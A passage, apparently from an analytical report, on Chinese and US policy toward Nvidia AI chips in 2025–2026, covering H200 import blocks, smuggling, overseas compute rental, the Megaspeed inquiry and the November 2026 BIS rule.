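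The most far-reaching order, issued that autumn, required new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two sources in a Reuters report carried by The Jakarta Post (2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) adds that a private company in a north-western province had to suspend a data centre where it had planned to use Nvidia chips. In December the Financial Times reported that China had added Huawei and Cambricon processors to an official procurement catalogue, according to the consultancy Trivium China.

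### The H200 at the border

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales made Beijing's choice harder. The H20 was weak enough that Chinese makers could hope to replace it, but the H200 is about six times as powerful. Chinese developers who favoured buying the H200 argued that without it they would fall behind the Americans.

Beijing first responded to Nvidia's H200 by blocking it at the border. In January 2026 customs authorities told their agents that the chip could not enter the country, three people told Reuters in a report carried by The Standard. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One source said the wording "is so severe that it is basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the measure would last. They were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development.

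Che Pan's October 2024 report holds up well against these events, though he is not confirmed to have reported on any of them. He was right about the direction of policy and that there was no formal ban. Fifteen months later, officials were still giving their most important instructions in private. But the later restrictions do not show that the 2024 advice had much force. Beijing took almost a year to turn it into restrictions that stopped sales, and in that time Washington's ban on the H20 had shown how unreliable the American supply was. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 from August 2025 led Jensen Huang to say that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

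By March the Chinese authorities had also partly relaxed the January block, approving the H200 in principle but without a date for its entry, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026). Huawei, meanwhile, had designed its new 950PR processor to make it easier for developers to switch from Nvidia's software, and planned to charge about 50,000 yuan (US$6,900) for the basic version, roughly a quarter of the price of an H200.

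In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could receive permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, a tenth of what Chinese companies had ordered. This division makes industrial sense because it lets developers use Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind, and reserves inference, which grows with every new user, for local makers.

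The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each approved company, but that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips held there.

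About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Because ten Chinese companies had American approval, their combined allowance could be as high as 1 million chips, which makes a stockpile of 600,000 possible.

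The sources' estimate of 600,000 chips is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At US$27,000 each, that many chips would be worth about US$16 billion. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China US$2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. That would buy about 89,000 H200s. Unless the estimate was too high, most of the stockpile must have come from earlier sales or still have belonged to Nvidia.

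Nvidia has left these products out of its sales forecast, and Kress did not explain why it had stopped shipping them to China. One obvious possible reason is Beijing's refusal to admit the chips, since Nvidia would gain little by adding to a stockpile its customers cannot use. Another possible reason is that Washington had tightened its own rules on indirect sales the day before.

Chinese companies other than the technology giants may be easier for Beijing to persuade. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies found Nvidia's products still popular but its market share likely to shrink as local firms took over. Most such companies use AI models but do not train the largest ones, so they need Nvidia's best chips less than ByteDance or Alibaba does.

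## Smuggling, and whether US controls can stop it

Chinese companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips through approved sales can buy chips smuggled into China in breach of US export rules. They can also rent time on chips in another country, which US rules largely did not restrict until November 2026.

The US government holds that limits on the most advanced chips work if it closes the routes through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for the bureau's latest curbs, which are meant to stop buyers from getting round the existing limits by using data centres abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that the senior Democrat and Republican on the House China committee saw a further advantage, writing in January 2025 that demand for American AI technology was a chance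 to "pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit".

Critics reply that the controls leak. Arisa Liu, a Taiwanese research fellow, told Pan in October 2024 that US sanctions on China's chip industry had "proven to be porous", after TechInsights found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei processor. Critics also say the controls push China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang has argued that selling to China helps keep it dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

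The two criticisms are in tension, because the more chips get past the controls, the less reason Chinese companies have to switch to Huawei. Both can be true if smuggled chips are available but scarce and expensive.

### Two forecasts of the diffusion rule

Che Pan's main contribution to this subject was two exclusives forecasting what became the AI diffusion rule of 13 January 2025. In December, *With China in sights, US plans curb on countries' advanced semiconductor access* forecast that the rule would come by the end of the month. In January, *US may unveil new rules limiting China access to AI chips before Biden goes* changed the forecast to President Biden's last week in office.

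The second date was right, though the story qualified it with "may". The first was probably a real plan that was delayed. The Chinese outlet icsmart also expected new rules before Christmas and reported that BIS had already submitted its draft, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Set to Impose New AI Chip Restrictions on China*.

The December story did better on content. Pan wrote that the measure would control shipments of powerful GPUs worldwide, to stop Chinese companies from getting them through countries that faced no restrictions. According to Nover's *One last crackdown on chips for Biden*, the Wall Street Journal expected only caps on sales to certain countries in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The final rule covered the whole world, as Pan's sources had said it would. But Bloomberg had the details before he did, describing the draft's country tiers on 8 January, five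 days before the announcement.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, were in the first and could keep buying with few limits. Most countries were in the second and faced a cap, which for most purchases was 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the third and remained barred.

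A cap limits smuggling even where inspectors catch nobody, because a country that can import only 50,000 chips can pass on no more than that. It also restricts every honest buyer in the same country, which was the main complaint. Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and its vice president Ned Finkle said it would "do nothing to enhance US security" and would weaken American competitiveness, GZERO Media reported.

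Most requirements of the rule, which Che Pan had correctly forecast, were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration promised a replacement, never enforced the rule, and formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026.

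### Grey-market prices and repairs

Che Pan's confirmed stories have less to do with the smuggling trade itself. From mid-September 2024 to the end of January 2025, none of his SCMP stories was mainly about grey-market sellers, their prices or the repair of banned chips. The closest is an exclusive of 10 January 2025, in which three sources told Pan that TSMC had cut ties with PowerAIR, a little-known Singapore company. TSMC had been reviewing its clients after its silicon was found in Huawei's processor, and the review pointed to a possible breach of US export controls. That case concerns who ordered chips from a factory, not the smuggling of finished Nvidia products.

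The best recent evidence on prices is an unbylined Reuters report from November 2026. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly US$900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia was charging US$27,000 per H200, or US$216,000 for eight, so the sellers wanted about four times the official price of the chips, although a server also contains other expensive parts.

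Growing demand and Beijing's refusal to let most H200s in explain this increase better than US controls do. Washington still banned H200 sales to China in October 2025 but lifted the ban that December, so the price tripled over a period in which the US made the chip easier to buy. An approved customer that brings H200s in indirectly may even be evading Chinese restrictions rather than American ones.

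Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US still bans, are a better test of the controls. The same person said sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for one. If so, banned chips do get through, but in numbers small enough to keep the price very high. These are asking prices from a single source, and nobody knows how many servers sold at them.

Repairs are another sign that banned chips are in use. Nvidia services only authorised products, so owners of smuggled ones have to get them repaired elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips, mainly A100s and H100s. The A100s could be stock from before the 2022 ban, but the H100s probably are not.

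Estimates of how many chips have reached China vary with which chips they count. Reuters' sources spoke of "small quantities" of H200s arriving by indirect routes. SemiAnalysis estimates that all the restricted Nvidia chips in China add up to more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short summary of its research. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. If the estimate is roughly right, critics have a strong case that chips are getting past the controls.

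### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips does not need to bring them into China. A cloud provider in Malaysia, for example, buys the servers, and the Chinese company sends its data and programs over the internet and pays for the computing time. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* contrasts this with buying the same processor, which the company could not legally do.

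US officials had known about this route for years. Before the October 2023 revision of the controls, one said the new rules would probably not restrict access to cloud computing but that the government would ask for comments on the risks, according to Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which he called "a real tool to sidestep" them. The House passed the bill.

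Renting chips is different from buying them through a foreign subsidiary. The 2023 revision had covered companies with a Chinese parent wherever they were, but it was unclear what still applied after the diffusion rule was abandoned. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to these companies needed a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

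By then rental had become a large part of China's supply. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated that overseas data centres provided about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this capacity would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Very roughly, then, Chinese firms could rent as much computing power abroad as SemiAnalysis thinks has reached China in restricted chips.

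The legal position is less settled than the word "loophole" implies. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also made assertions about the status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions significant "but contestable". Providers that thought they were acting lawfully may have to argue that they were.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, shows why officials find it hard to distinguish rental from smuggling. Megaspeed serves Chinese customers with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. US authorities suspect that it also diverted advanced chips to China. Both businesses begin with the same purchase, so an export licence officer could not tell them apart from the order. Someone has to check later whether the servers are still where the buyer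 said they would be.

The Commerce and Justice departments described the case in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). According to the statement, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry.

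The statement referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", so it does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Singapore has also confirmed that it investigated the company over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

The Megaspeed case has also become a dispute about enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If Trump's suggestion is right, a stricter rule would not have removed the political obstacle to enforcement.

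Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid the scrutiny of Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The board has also set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls.

### The curbs of November 2026

BIS released its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. In its press release, the bureau unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It has two main parts, one on rental and one on physical diversion.

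The rules on rental now require a seller anywhere in the world to get a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, and data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if the data centre's owner starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

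The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each, or 95 eight-chip servers. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A cluster of that size has a total TPP of 32.4 million, nearly three times the limit. A Chinese start-up can therefore still rent enough chips to run a modest service, but a company that wants to train a leading model abroad will need a provider with a licence.

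BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Customers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt. The requirement is much narrower than the diffusion rule's worldwide caps, but it targets the same third-country trade that Che Pan's sources described two years earlier.

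Nvidia appears to have gone further than the rule required. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 26 November that the company had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers about it. The report's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia did not immediately comment.

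Paperwork may be causing the halt. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Lenders were also holding back about US$500 million from Aolani, a Singapore provider that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. SemiAnalysis counts US$12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

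Chinese companies have said that the curbs hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Executives have some reason to blame Washington for delays, but they also have reason to reassure shareholders, so these admissions are worth taking seriously. They suggest that closing third-country routes works, at least for rental. A data centre is easier to police than a shipment of servers because it has a fixed address, lenders and known customers.

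The critics' argument about self-reliance is about the longer term. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that the curbs would make Chinese chips a priority for companies that had treated them as a back-up. Few of these chips are available for now. SMIC is working at 98 per cent of capacity, and customers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest processors. Benjamin Ho of Maybank thought that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from rivals like Alibaba.

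Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training their models at home and using foreign data centres for inference, even though China's own chips are better suited to inference than to training.
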